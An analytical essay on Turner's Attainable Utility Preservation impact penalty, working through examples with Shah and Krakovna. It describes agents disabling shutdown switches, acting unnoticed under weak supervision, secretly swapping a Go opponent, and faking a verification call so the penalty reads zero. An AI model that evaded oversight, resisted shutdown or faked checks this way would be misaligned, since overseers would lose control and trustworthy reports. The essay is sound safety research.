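One of them states that an agent does nothing if it is certain to be off by the end of the epoch no matter what it does. The proof relies on both windows being empty by then, which makes all long-term penalties 0. These include ImpactUnit, the penalty for making the reference paperclip, and when ImpactUnit is 0, the rule forbids every action except ∅. The argument fails if the utilities read the full history, because the record of an agent that made a paperclip differs from the record of one that didn't, and a utility that counts paperclips can score them differently even after both agents are off.

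Another result is that an agent won't avoid shutdown if the scaled penalty for doing so exceeds everything it could gain by staying on. This remains true with the full history, since it only compares the penalty with the gain, but the full history removes the main reason to expect a large penalty. The remaining result is that if an agent already prefers doing nothing both to disabling its switch and to using it, AUP won't change that preference. This requires only that doing nothing has a penalty of 0 and that no penalty is negative, so it holds with or without the full history.

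How much of the penalty for disabling the switch remains depends on how the designer writes the utilities. Suppose each location utility reads the full history and is 1 if the agent's *last recorded* position is the right one. If the human shuts the agent off in the left square, the utility for that square stays at 1, and only the other two lose anything. At a 95% chance of shutdown, the penalty for disabling the switch is

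$$\tfrac13\big(|1-1|+|1-0.05|+|1-0.05|\big)\approx0.63$$

Now suppose each utility is 1 if the agent has *ever* been in the corresponding square, and the agent has already visited all three. Nothing can lower these utilities, so disabling the switch incurs no penalty.

| How the three utilities are scored | Penalty for disabling | Scaled | Penalty for self-shutdown | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
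| Window | 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Full history, last recorded square | 0.63 | 1.27 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Full history, squares ever visited (all three) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the last of these sets, an agent whose goal is to end up in the right square and that expects with certainty to be shut down gets 1 for disabling the switch and 0 for doing nothing, so it disables the switch.

### Anything that changes the chance of shutdown

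The empty window also has a drawback. If shutdown sets every attainable utility to 0, then any action that makes people slightly more or less likely to switch the agent off changes all of them. Suppose each attainable utility would be 1 without shutdown, and an action raises the chance of shutdown by two percentage points. Each utility then falls by 0.02. With an ImpactUnit of 0.001 and an $N$ of 5, the scaled penalty is 4, which rules out the action.

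Shah worried that this could leave an AUP agent unable to do anything useful. People might accept the action that defines the ImpactUnit, but every other action might make them slightly more likely to turn the agent off. Turner saw the sensitivity as an advantage and called it an approval incentive. If people commit in advance to shutting the agent down only when it behaves badly, the agent has a strong reason to avoid actions they would dislike. He acknowledged that the agent might still do small bad things if it was practically sure nobody would find out. The incentive is therefore limited by how well people supervise the agent, and a more capable agent will probably be better at judging what they will notice.

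### An obstacle or a supervisor

Krakovna objected that AUP can't distinguish a supervisor from an obstacle. A shutdown button in a gridworld could represent a person's instruction, which the agent should obey, or just something in the way, which the agent should disable, and nothing in the gridworld determines which it is.

Suppose we replace the human in the off-switch example with a loose beam that has a 95% chance of falling and destroying the agent. The attainable utility is 0.05 if the agent does nothing and 1 if it props up the beam, so the penalty for propping it up is 0.95, the same as for disabling the switch.

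Turner proposed increasing $N$ if the agent wasn't overcoming obstacles. Krakovna asked whether this would also bring back the shutdown problem. Turner said it wouldn't, because $N$ is in the denominator of the penalty. But a larger denominator shrinks the penalty for disabling the switch just as much as the penalty for propping up the beam. In this example, no value of $N$ makes the agent do one and not the other.

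The same difficulty arises whenever doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna pointed out that for the agent on the winding road, the penalty for steering grows with the harm a crash would do. If enough people are standing by the road, the penalty outweighs the reward for arriving, and the agent lets the car crash. Turner suggested that the agent could build a self-driving car and start it with a single action. Krakovna replied that the comparison would then be with never having started the car, so the agent would be penalized for everything people did in response to it. AUP's step-by-step baseline was supposed to avoid such penalties.

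Krakovna preferred to handle shutdown with a separate technique and let the impact penalty count only losses. This would remove the penalty for propping up the beam, but also the penalty for disabling the switch, leaving only the 0.05 penalty for self-shutdown. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* notes that penalising changes in both directions can get in the way of desirable changes more than penalising losses alone. Turner was happy to accept that drawback. He wanted to use AUP for limited systems that would help with specific research problems, and he liked that they wouldn't go far to improve themselves.

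### One auxiliary utility and the power conjecture

In the off-switch example, the three location utilities always change together, and any one of them would give the same penalties. A utility that is 1 whenever the agent is running, which Turner calls $u_1$, would also give the same penalties. Its attainable value is roughly the agent's chance of keeping itself switched on, which is 0.05 if it does nothing, 1 if it disables the switch, and 0 if it shuts itself down.

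$u_1$ depends on the window more than any other utility in the proposal. In its simplest form, it is 1 for any record that isn't empty. Applied to the full history, it would stay at 1 from the agent's first observation onwards, because that observation never leaves the record. A designer could fix this by checking whether the record is long enough, but the window makes that check unnecessary.

Turner suggested that an auxiliary set containing only $u_1$, or only the agent's own utility, might be enough for an advanced agent. He conjectured that AUP works for such agents because of a "common utility achievement currency of power". Money, energy, computing capacity and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so an agent that gains or loses them changes almost all of its attainable utilities. If so, the choice of auxiliary goals hardly matters, and a random handful would probably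 do. For less capable agents, he recommended goals related to their surroundings. He expected a factory robot with auxiliary utilities about cleaning and stacking pallets, for example, to move around fairly carefully.

Krakovna said she couldn't see why random utilities would work. Turner answered that the goals needn't resemble human ones, as long as the agent's ability to achieve them rises and falls with people's ability to achieve theirs. The off-switch fits this well, since a switched-off agent can't do anything, but the paint example doesn't. Painting the floor red leaves the agent just as likely to stay on, so with $u_1$ as the only auxiliary utility the penalty for painting is 0 instead of ¼. The penalty for locking itself in the closet is also 0, if nobody is more likely to switch it off there. Power therefore seems to be a good measure of whether an agent is taking over but a poor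 measure of whether it is making a mess.

### Penalising gains at the agent's own goal

Turner's later work emphasised power even more. He describes an ideal version of AUP that penalises the agent for changing its power. A paperclip-making agent of this kind would make its production a little more efficient, but it wouldn't build lots of factories or copy itself. The argument rests on Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, which is that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give agents a reason to seek power. If that is right, an agent without this reason is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even if nobody has told it what people value. Turner acknowledged that a formula might fail to capture the idea, and that limiting power would hold back good agents as well as bad ones.

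In *Attainable Utility Preservation: Scaling to Superhuman* (2020), TurnTrout tries to find such a formula. It starts with survival as the only auxiliary reward, then describes a loophole. A clever agent could build a machine that detects when the agent is pursuing survival and keeps its chance of surviving at the original level. The agent's measured ability to survive would then stay the same however much power it gained for other purposes. TurnTrout's remedy was to use the agent's own reward $R$ as the auxiliary reward, since an agent can't get better at pursuing $R$ while its ability to pursue $R$ stays the same.

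Turner pointed out that a penalty can only subtract, so the agent can never achieve more on $R$ minus the penalty than on $R$ alone. This was a response to the worry that the agent, which actually maximises the combined goal, could get better at it while its ability to pursue $R$ alone stayed low. The agent's ability to pursue the combined goal can still rise up to that limit.

After several corrections, the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ became

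$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb E[V_R(s')]-\mathbb E[V_R(s'')],\,0\big)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

$V_R$ is the most reward the agent can expect from a state onwards, with later rewards discounted. The state after the action is $s'$, and the state after doing nothing is $s''$. The numerator is the agent's gain in expected future reward compared with doing nothing. It leaves out reward earned on the current step, because Turner wanted to penalise gaining power rather than simply doing the task. The denominator is what the agent loses by idling for one step, which keeps the penalty from fading when all the changes are small. $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. Losses no longer count, so the agent can use up a one-off opportunity without penalty.

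Krakovna thought that such an agent would either do nothing or simply maximise its reward, depending on $\lambda$, and she credited Shah with a similar point. For example, suppose the agent's only reward is 1 for entering a square five steps away, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Each of the first four steps improves its prospects by slightly more than idling for a step would reduce them, so the fraction is 1/0.99 and the penalty is about $1.01\lambda$ per step. The fifth step earns the reward and carries no penalty. The total discounted value of the walk is about $0.96-3.98\lambda$, so the agent walks straight to the square if $\lambda$ is below about 0.24 and otherwise never sets out.

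We can't tell from one route on a grid whether a richer world would offer an intermediate option. Krakovna proposed a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. For some range of $\lambda$, a good penalty should lead the agent to put the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world, instead of switching directly between takeover and inaction as $\lambda$ changes. When Krakovna proposed this, Turner had tried the formula only on a small shutdown gridworld.

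Shah questioned whether the idea made sense even informally. He didn't know what it would mean to pursue a goal without becoming more able to achieve it, other than taking whatever reward was immediately available. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month and threatening to fire them for increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make the workers stay longer, or switch to a steel that produced fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner thought these were good questions and had no answers, but he still felt the idea had some merit.

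Shah raised a more basic objection, asking why limiting the agent's ability to pursue its own reward should keep people able to pursue what they want. A catastrophe is a loss of what *people* can attain, and an impact penalty is needed only because the agent's reward differs from what people want. The penalty would have to protect people by keeping the agent's power low, so that they could carry on much as before. Shah doubted that it would do this unless it was so strong that the agent did nothing.

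Krakovna doubted that low power would be enough anyway. She imagined an AI whose task is to design new viruses in a laboratory. Reading biology textbooks makes the AI better at the task, so it is penalized for reading them. Letting a virus escape may kill almost everyone, but it incurs no penalty if it doesn't help the AI design more viruses. Pandemics and accidental nuclear wars can happen without anyone taking over the world. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because it describes a catastrophe that the formula would not penalize even if it measured the agent's power perfectly.

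Turner replied that he was mainly concerned with superintelligent agents, which he expected to have large impacts mainly by seeking power. He said a smart enough agent would avoid breaking vases because it would get into trouble for it, as long as people still had power over it. He agreed that his equations didn't work as well as he had hoped, and that using the agent's own reward was unsuitable for preventing ordinary side effects. Turner and his co-authors tried using the agent's own reward in SafeLife, a grid-based game with patterns that an agent can easily destroy. The agent did about as much damage as one trained with no penalty, because changes in its ability to earn its own reward were not correlated with the side effects.

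## An opponent replaced without any visible sign

In the jumping-jack example, the window left out what the agent had already achieved. A window can also leave out a fact about the present that only an earlier action reveals. The participant who had objected to Turner's description of AUP gave an example in the same discussion.

An agent is playing Go online against a human called Rohin, and one of the auxiliary goals is to beat him. The obvious utility function gives 1 to a series of screens showing a valid game that ends in a win for the agent, and 0 to anything else. At the start of the game, the agent uses one action to permanently replace Rohin with GNU Go, a simple Go program. The screen still shows the name "Rohin". The agent can no longer beat Rohin, but if the utility function starts reading at the next step, a win over the program scores the same as a win over him.

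Turner's alien picture largely satisfied Shah about the jumping jacks, but it helps less here. It makes sense that an alien shouldn't get credit for someone else's jumping jacks, but the opponent's identity isn't a matter of credit. An alien that wanted to beat Rohin, and had inherited the agent's knowledge of the swap, would conclude that it had no chance.

### Weak, strong and equal programs

Suppose the agent has a 0.4 chance of beating Rohin if it does its best. It can make the swap only before the first move, the game has no clock, and the horizon is long enough to finish the game. Let $u_R$ be 1 if the record shows a win against an opponent named "Rohin" and does not contain the swap, and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, $u_R$ is the only auxiliary utility and has a weight of 1.

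When the auxiliary utility reads the full history, the attainable utility is 0.4 if the agent does nothing. It is 0 after the swap, because the swap stays in the history permanently. The penalty is therefore 0.4, whichever program replaces the opponent.

If the window opens just after the action, it never contains the swap, so the penalty depends only on the agent's chance of winning. Against a program exactly as strong as Rohin, that chance is still 0.4, so the penalty is 0. Against a weaker program, where the chance is 0.9, the penalty is 0.5.

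| Opponent after the action | Attainable $u_R$, full history | Penalty, full history | Attainable $u_R$, window | Penalty, window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin (the agent did nothing) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Program as strong as Rohin | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Weaker program | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Stronger program | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The window's penalty for the weaker program is larger than the full-history penalty, but it measures a gain when the agent has actually lost all ability to beat Rohin. The penalty would also be 0.5 if the agent had found a book of openings that raised its chance against the real Rohin from 0.4 to 0.9. If the window's penalty counted only losses, as Krakovna preferred, it would be 0.

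The agent's model takes the swap into account and correctly predicts weak moves, which is where the 0.9 comes from, so the model isn't the source of the problem. The agent's knowledge of the swap affects its predictions about the game but not the score that $u_R$ gives to a win.

It also matters that the agent can make the swap only before the first move. Suppose it could also make the swap one step later, and the auxiliary utility depended only on the screens and not on the agent's actions. An agent that did nothing now and then pursued this utility would bring in the weaker program at the next step. The attainable utility would be 0.9 whether or not the agent made the swap now, so the immediate penalty for swapping now would be 0. $u_R$ avoids this problem because a later swap would fall inside the window and reduce the score to 0.

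If the agent's own goal is also to win, and that goal depends only on the screens, swapping in the weaker program raises its expected score by 0.5. The unscaled penalty is also 0.5. Leaving aside penalties for the moves themselves, the agent makes the swap whenever $N\cdot\text{ImpactUnit}$ is greater than 1, the same threshold as in the off-switch example.

### Asking for proof

Turner replied that the utility function in the example never checks whether the agent is playing the right person, even when the agent does nothing. He thought this caused the inconsistency. He argued that the swap would produce the correct difference if the utility required this check before giving a high score.

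Suppose the agent can phone Rohin once after the game and ask whether he played it. Rohin answers with probability 0.9 and always tells the truth. A new utility is 1 if the screens show a win and a voice on the phone confirms that Rohin was the opponent. If the agent does nothing now, the attainable utility is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. After the swap, Rohin would say that he didn't play, so the attainable utility is 0, however weak the program is. The penalty is therefore 0.36, close to the full-history figure of 0.4, even though the window doesn't contain the swap.

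So the check works, provided the agent can't fake it. An agent devoted entirely to this utility would fake the phone call if that helped. Suppose it could divert the call to a program that imitates Rohin's voice, with a 0.4 probability of success. After bringing in the weaker Go program, the agent could attain 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. It could attain the same by playing Rohin and phoning him honestly, so the easier game offsets the harder phone call and the penalty is 0. The designer could write the utility so that a diverted call scores 0, but would have to think of that trick and every other way to get a false confirmation.

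The other participant didn't accept that the utility was inconsistent, and asked Turner to suppose that it does depend on the name on the screen, that the swap makes the name unreliable, and that the same utility would give a low score to the agent's entire record. $u_R$ fits this description. The name "Rohin" is good evidence of who is playing as long as nobody has tampered with the game, and with the full history $u_R$ counts the name as evidence only then. The function is the same in both columns of the table, but cutting off the start of the record removes the only reason to distrust the name.

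Some agents cannot check whether their opponent has been replaced. Suppose the agent's only contact with the world is the Go screen, and the program plays exactly as Rohin would. If the designer accepts the name on the screen as proof, the attainable utility is 0.4 both after doing nothing and after the swap. If the designer decides that nothing on the screen is good enough, the attainable utility is 0 in both cases. Either way, the swap doesn't change the attainable utility, so the penalty is 0.

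How widely Turner's reply applies therefore depends on what the agent can find out later. A robot that can make phone calls and read server logs could probably discover the swap, since Rohin would remember being cut off from the game, but a program that sees only a board might never discover it. Giving an agent more ways to check should help, but a capable agent with many ways to check probably also has more ways to fake the results.

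### When no later observation differs

The Go screen is an example of a general result. If an action does not change what the agent will observe, whatever the agent does afterwards, then no utility applied to a later window can reflect that action.

To state this exactly, suppose the agent either takes action $a$ at step $t$ or does nothing (∅). Let $x=o_ta_{t+1}o_{t+1}\ldots$ be the record of everything that follows, up to the horizon. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing each later action, given what has happened so far. With a policy and the agent's model, each possible record has a probability, which is $P^\pi(x\mid a)$ after $a$ and $P^\pi(x\mid\varnothing)$ after doing nothing. The result is:

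*If $P^\pi(x\mid a)=P^\pi(x\mid\varnothing)$ for every later policy $\pi$ and every record $x$, then $Q_u(a)=Q_u(\varnothing)$ for every utility $u$ that depends only on a window inside $x$.*

For the proof, write $w(x)$ for the part of $x$ that falls inside the window. The expectimax finds the highest expected score that any later policy can achieve, so for $b=a$ or $b=\varnothing$,

$$Q_u(b)=\max_\pi\sum_x P^\pi(x\mid b)\,u(w(x))$$

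The score $u(w(x))$ doesn't depend on whether $b$ was $a$ or ∅, because the window doesn't contain that action. By assumption, the probabilities don't depend on it either, so each policy has the same expected score in both cases. The agent has the same policies to choose from in both cases, even though it remembers which action it took, so the highest expected score is also the same. Each term of the penalty is then 0, so the penalty is 0 for any auxiliary set and any weights.

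The same argument applies to the long-term penalty, where the maximum covers only policies that wait until the end of the plan and then do their best. Waiting longer can't help if there is never anything to observe. In a 2021 conversation on AXRP, Turner said that his later experiments included comparisons both after a single step and at the end of an episode of 15 or 20 steps.

The penalty for $u_R$ is 0 in the table because the agent could beat the program exactly as often as it could beat Rohin. For the penalty to be 0 on *every* window utility, the program must also play like him. If it opens in a particular corner more often than Rohin does, a utility that is 1 when the opponent opens in that corner has a higher attainable value after the swap.

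More generally, suppose that for some fixed series of later actions, one record in the window is more likely after $a$ than after ∅. Take the utility that is 1 for that record and 0 for all others. Its attainable value is the probability of the record's observations if the agent takes the record's actions, so it is higher after $a$. In such cases there is always some utility whose attainable value differs, but a designer who picks a handful of goals is unlikely to include it. Even if the designer did, the penalty would be for a change in the opponent's openings, and its size would have little to do with the loss of Rohin.

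The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) has a similar structure. The machine gives the people inside it a convincing illusion of a good life. Someone who judged a life only by the experiences after the decision to enter would have no objection to the machine, because they would be ignoring the decision, which shows that those experiences aren't real.

### A small chance of discovery

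In practice, an action will rarely leave *exactly* the same observations to come. The result has an approximate version for actions that are only hard to detect. The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is the largest difference between the chances they give to any event. Suppose this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for every later policy. Since $u$ is between 0 and 1, no policy's expected score can differ by more than $\varepsilon$ between the two cases, and neither can the maximum:

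$$|Q_u(a)-Q_u(\varnothing)|\le\varepsilon$$

If the weights add up to at most 1, as they do in Turner's theoretical version, the unscaled penalty is also at most $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the agent sees only the Go screen, but there is a 5% chance that Rohin complains and the people in charge switch the agent off before the game ends. If the replacement program plays just like Rohin, the attainable utility after the swap is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. The penalty is therefore 0.02, well below the full-history penalty of 0.4. With the same ImpactUnit and $N$ as in the earlier example of an action that made shutdown slightly more likely, this is still enough to prevent the swap.

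A shutdown changes what the agent observes, since the observations stop. A hidden action can therefore still be penalized if people discover it and switch the agent off, even if the agent could never have detected the effects by itself. This is the approval incentive again, and it still depends on how well people supervise the agent.

### Goals that reward the hidden act

The agent's own goal covers the full history, so a hidden action can increase its score on that goal while the penalty stays at 0. For example, suppose an agent's utility is 1 if its history contains the swap and 0 otherwise. If the replacement is undetectable, the swap scores 1 and doing nothing scores 0. Lowering $N$ doesn't help, because a penalty of 0 is still 0 after scaling.

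One commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* asked whether anything made a plan of this general kind implausible, even for a very strong optimiser. Such a plan would score well on the agent's own goal, give every other utility the same value as doing nothing, and go against what people care about. If the other utilities depend only on later windows, any undetectable action gives them the same value as doing nothing. Whether it is also harmful, or useful to the agent, depends on the action and the agent's goal.

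An undetectable swap is also a problem for Turner's argument for using the agent's abilities as a proxy for people's abilities. On AXRP, he said that if people can still correct the agent, and the agent can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much people can lose. He added that this assumes the agent's attainable values track people's, which isn't always true. After the swap, someone who asks the agent to play Rohin gets a game against a program instead. The person has lost something, although none of the agent's attainable utilities has changed. In the later experiments Turner described on the podcast, the auxiliary goals were rewards for states of the environment, which could in principle include the opponent's identity.

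### Where the window opens

The result depends on the window leaving out the action itself. Later in the discussion, Turner attributed the problem to a separate issue, the omission of the plan's last step, $t+n$, from his calculation of attainable utility. He expected to fix this soon and thought the fix would also resolve the Go example.

If the window does start with the penalised action, $u_R$ works as intended. The attainable utility is 0 after the swap, because the window contains it, and 0.4 after doing nothing. The penalty is therefore 0.4, the same as with the full history, even if every later screen is identical.

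But including step $t+n$ puts only one action in each plan inside its own long-term window. Suppose the agent plans to make the swap at step $t$ and then play two moves, so that $n=2$. To compute the long-term penalty for the swap, the agent imagines making it and then waiting two steps. In Turner's formula, $Q_u$ then scores a window that opens at step $t+2$, with the second null action, so the swap is not in it. In general, the long-term window for action $a_{t+k}$ opens $n-k$ steps after that action, so it contains the action only when $k=n$.

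The immediate penalty doesn't fill the gap as Turner defined it, because it starts at step $t+k+1$, just after the action. A designer would have to start it one step earlier to include every penalised action.

| Window used for action $a_{t+k}$ | Opens at step | Penalty for the swap, equal program |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, as Turner defined it | $t+k+1$ | 0 |
| Immediate, one step earlier | $t+k$ | 0.4 |
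| Long-term, without the plan's last step | $t+n+1$ | 0 |
| Long-term, with the plan's last step | $t+n$ | 0.4 if the swap is the last action, otherwise 0 |
| Full history | 1 | 0.4 |

Starting the immediate window one step earlier is an easy change. Turner proposed taking the larger of the two penalties, so this change alone would give the swap a penalty of 0.4.

Including the action in the window also has a drawback, because a utility can then penalise the action regardless of its consequences. Another commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, criticising one of Turner's proofs, described a utility that is 1 for any history that continues with a chosen action and 0 for any that continues with ∅. A window that starts with the action can contain the same information. The attainable value of such a utility is 1 after the action and 0 after doing nothing, so it adds 1 to the penalty before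 weighting, whether the action replaces Rohin or switches on a lamp.

$u_R$ uses this power sensibly because the designer knew the swap was possible and wrote it into the definition. An agent could interfere with a game in many other ways, such as bribing Rohin to lose or giving him a false picture of the board. The designer has to list every one that later observations don't reveal. Impact penalties were supposed to make such lists unnecessary.

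### A swap in two steps

The meaning of an action can also depend on what came before it. Suppose the agent first writes a script that replaces Rohin with an equally strong program, then runs it with a command that doesn't mention its contents. Suppose also that $u_R$ can detect the swap if the record contains both the script and the command, and that the immediate window starts at the penalised action.

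After the agent writes the script, it can still play Rohin and win with probability 0.4, so the penalty is 0. When it runs the script, the window contains the command but not the script, so nothing in it shows that the command is a swap. The attainable utility is 0.4, the same as after doing nothing, so the penalty is again 0. With the full history, writing the script still has no penalty, but running it has a penalty of 0.4, because the record contains both the script and the command.

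A designer could make $u_R$ return 0 whenever the agent runs a script that the window doesn't explain. But then running a harmless script, such as one that changes the colour of the board, would bring the same penalty of 0.4, because the window has no information that distinguishes it from a harmful one.

The full history also has a starting point, as Turner pointed out again in this exchange. It always includes the action being considered, so it avoids the problem with a one-step swap. But suppose someone else wrote the script before the agent started and told the agent what it does, and this information is in the agent's model but not in its record. The full history then contains only the command to run the script. The agent knows that running the script will remove Rohin, but the full-history penalty for doing so is 0.

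## Using every computable utility

A designer who writes the auxiliary goals by hand can leave out the one that matters. The 2018 theoretical version of AUP avoids this by including in its auxiliary set $\mathcal U$ every utility function that a program could calculate. Some of these functions reward the sight of an unbroken vase, but most reward things nobody wants, such as an even number of red pixels in the last camera image.

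Each utility's weight, $2^{-\ell(u)}$, halves with every extra bit in its program. A 10-bit program gets a weight of about a thousandth, and a 30-bit program about a billionth.

There are infinitely many utilities, but their weights add up to at most 1 if no valid program is the beginning of another. For example, if the only valid programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, which add up to 1. In general, a program's weight is the chance that a series of fair coin tosses, read as bits, begins with that program. No series can begin with two different valid programs, so these chances can't add up to more than 1. Turner needs this bound for his proof that the penalty for a single action never exceeds 1. The forum post *a utility maximizing varient of aixi* uses the same fact about AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment.

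### Leaving out human values

Turner wanted an impact measure to be "value-agnostic", so that an agent could compute it without knowing much about what people want. A set that contains every computable utility seems to meet this condition because nobody picks the goals, but the designer still has to choose a programming language and a way to encode actions and observations as bits. Changing the language changes each $\ell(u)$ by at most a fixed number of bits, but a 20-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

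The goals that people care about get almost no weight. A program that can recognise an intact vase in a stream of camera images might take 10,000 bits, which gives it a weight of $2^{-10000}$. Turner accepted that complex, human-relevant utilities make up little of the total, but he argued in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that the penalty would register important changes anyway. If people judge an action to have a large impact *objectively*, their reason can't depend on complicated human values, so it should be simple enough for a short program to express. Many other utilities should then share that reason, and the action should change many attainable utilities at once.

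The argument's weak step is assuming that a reason that is simple to state gives a rule that is simple to compute. "The moon is gone" is a short sentence, but a utility function is computed only from the agent's record, and a program that detects the loss of the moon from camera images has to recognise the moon first. The argument works better for changes that affect what the agent can do in general, such as the loss of its power supply.

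### The theorem

Turner also offered a formal result, which he called "no free attainable utility":

*If $Q_{u_A}(h_{<t}a)\neq Q_{u_A}(h_{<t}\varnothing)$, then there is a utility $u$ in $\mathcal U$, different from $u_A$, with $Q_u(h_{<t}a)\neq Q_u(h_{<t}\varnothing)$.*

The theorem means that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without also changing its ability to achieve some other goal. Turner concluded that if doing nothing isn't best for $u_A$, no plan that maximises $u_A$ leaves all the other attainable utilities unchanged. That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which covers only actions that change attainable $u_A$. In the example with the bucket, the theorem doesn't cover painting the square, because the agent's ability to have a painted square is 1 whether it paints now or waits.

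His proof considers the case where attainable $u_A$ is higher after $a$ than after ∅. The agent fully controls its own actions either way, so the increase must come from what it observes. Some observation $o_A$ must therefore score highly on $u_A$ and be more likely after $a$ than after ∅. At least one other utility also gives $o_A$ a high score, and every such utility becomes more attainable too. The case where attainable $u_A$ falls is similar.

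A commenter on the post found this unclear. The proof doesn't define "high-scoring", and an action that makes a good outcome more likely can also make a bad outcome more likely. For example, suppose the agent always sees a yellow light after doing nothing, while after $a$ it sees green with probability 0.3 and red with probability 0.7. If $u_A$ gives 1 to green and 0 to the other colours, $a$ raises its attainable value from 0 to 0.3. A utility that gives 1 to green, 0.5 to yellow and 0 to red also ranks green highest, but $a$ lowers its attainable value from 0.5 to 0.3. If yellow were worth 0.3 instead, $a$ wouldn't change the attainable value.

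The theorem is still true, and it has a much shorter proof. Let $u=\tfrac12u_A$, a computable utility that differs from $u_A$. Its attainable value is always half that of $u_A$, so whenever one changes, the other does too. This proof works wherever the window opens, but it also shows that the theorem guarantees little, because a rescaled copy of the agent's own goal hardly counts as another goal.

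The commenter proposed using the utility mentioned earlier that is 1 on histories that continue with the chosen action and 0 on those that continue with ∅. Taking the action always changes this utility's attainable value, which proves the theorem without its premise. Any action other than ∅ therefore changes some attainable utility, even if the action has no effect on the agent's own goal or on anything else.

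### A disconnected button

An agent can either do nothing or press a button. The button isn't connected to anything, and the agent's only sensor always shows a dark room. The auxiliary utilities score a window one step long, so the only possible records are "nothing, dark" and "press, dark". If we allow only scores of 0 and 1, there are four possible utilities, and we give each one a weight of ¼.

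If the window includes the action, pressing the button produces one record and doing nothing produces the other. If the window starts one step later, the agent can still produce either record, whatever it has just done, so each attainable utility is the higher of the two records' scores.

| Score for "nothing, dark" | Score for "press, dark" | Change in attainable utility, action inside the window | Change, action outside the window |
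|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Penalty for pressing** | | **½** | **0** |

So if the utilities can read the button press, the agent receives half of the largest possible penalty for pressing a button that does nothing. If they can't, it receives no penalty. The full history always contains the press, so using it causes the same problem as using the window that starts with the action.

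With equal weights, the problem shrinks as the horizon lengthens. Most rules that score long records give a 1 to at least one record that starts with a press and at least one that doesn't, so the agent can score a 1 whether or not it presses. If we again include every rule that gives only 0s and 1s, the penalty falls to 0.375 with one more step in the window, 0.117 with two and 0.008 with three.

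Weighting by program length prevents the penalty from fading like this. The rule "1 if the first action in the window is a press" has the same short program however long the window is. Pressing always changes the rule's attainable value from 0 to 1, so the penalty is never lower than the rule's weight. If the utilities read the full history up to the same horizon, a program can find the press by counting back from the end of the record, which takes only slightly more code.

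### A bias towards inaction

Rohin Shah thought the theorem showed that the penalty biases the agent towards doing nothing, not that AUP measures impact. Turner preferred to say that no clever complete plan can move the agent towards its goal without changing other things. He thought this was some evidence that AUP measures impact universally, but granted that the theorem holds only for the set of all computable utilities. Shah disagreed about full histories, for which he found the theorem "decidedly trivial". He thought utilities on windows might be different and wanted to understand them better before judging.

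The disconnected button supports Shah on full histories. If acting at all is enough to change some attainable utility, that change can't be evidence that the action did anything. With a window that opens after the action, the theorem has slightly more content, because attainable $u_A$ can then change only if the later observations change. But the theorem still doesn't determine the size of the penalty. As in the Go example, the utility guaranteed to change may reward a single record. A program that picks out one long record may itself be very long, so the guaranteed change can have negligible weight.

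Shah gave a blunter example of a bias towards inaction, in which the penalty is 1.01 for every action except ∅. An agent whose own utility never exceeds 1 then never acts. Shah pointed out that this penalty meets all of Turner's published requirements for an impact measure except the requirement that it express a natural concept. It arguably meets that one too, he added, since it's natural enough to think that anything other than inaction has an impact. His point was that Turner's list didn't require that the agent be able to do something useful.

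He also objected to the rule that gives a flat penalty of 1.01 to any action the agent expects to raise the ImpactUnit. By default, he would expect it to rule out about half of all actions. This seems likely with every computable utility in the set, because almost anything the agent does will shift the ImpactUnit slightly, up or down. Turner called the objection a great point.

### Vases and flowerpots

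An infinite auxiliary set can also fail in the opposite direction. Shah imagined a room in which nobody can repair a broken vase or flowerpot. The agent's own goal is to stand in a particular place. Every auxiliary utility rewards intact vases and flowerpots, and the utilities differ only in the relative weights they give the two.

With one vase and one flowerpot, we can write such a utility as

$$u_w=w\,v+(1-w)f$$

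where $v$ is 1 if the vase is intact at the end of the window and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is the same for the flowerpot. There is one utility for each fraction $w$ between 0 and 1, so the set is infinite. If both objects are intact, breaking the vase lowers attainable $u_w$ from 1 to $1-w$, and the agent gets a penalty.

But if both objects are already broken when the agent starts, every auxiliary attainable utility is 0 and stays at 0. Suppose the agent wants to stand in a spot behind a wall and can get there only by blowing up the wall. The explosion raises the agent's own attainable utility from 0 to 1 but changes none of the auxiliary ones. The theorem therefore fails for this set, and the raw penalty is 0 for every action, including the explosion.

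Under Turner's other rules, the agent does nothing. Making the reference paperclip doesn't affect any of these utilities either, so the ImpactUnit is 0, and the agent gets the flat penalty for every action except ∅. Without the flat penalty rule, the same auxiliary set wouldn't restrict the agent at all.

Turner agreed that the theorem needn't hold for smaller sets, even infinite ones. He still suspected that it held in the real world for many finite sets, because power helps with almost any goal, as long as the attainable utilities aren't always 0. The full set $\mathcal U$ avoids Shah's example because it contains utilities that reward the sight of a standing wall and others that reward the agent for staying switched on. A designer who replaces $\mathcal U$ with something computable loses that guarantee and has to check that the chosen goals depend on different parts of the world, unlike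 Shah's infinite set, whose goals all depended on the same two objects.

### Turner's three kinds of utility

If most utilities in $\mathcal U$ are meaningless to people, it isn't obvious why their sum should track anything important. Turner's answer was to divide them into three kinds:

- Some never change their score, except that they give 0 to an empty record.
- Some are arbitrary, and switch from 0 to 1 or back after a specific history.
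- Some give better scores for more effort. An example would be a utility that is 1 if the factors of a certain enormous number appear on the agent's screen.

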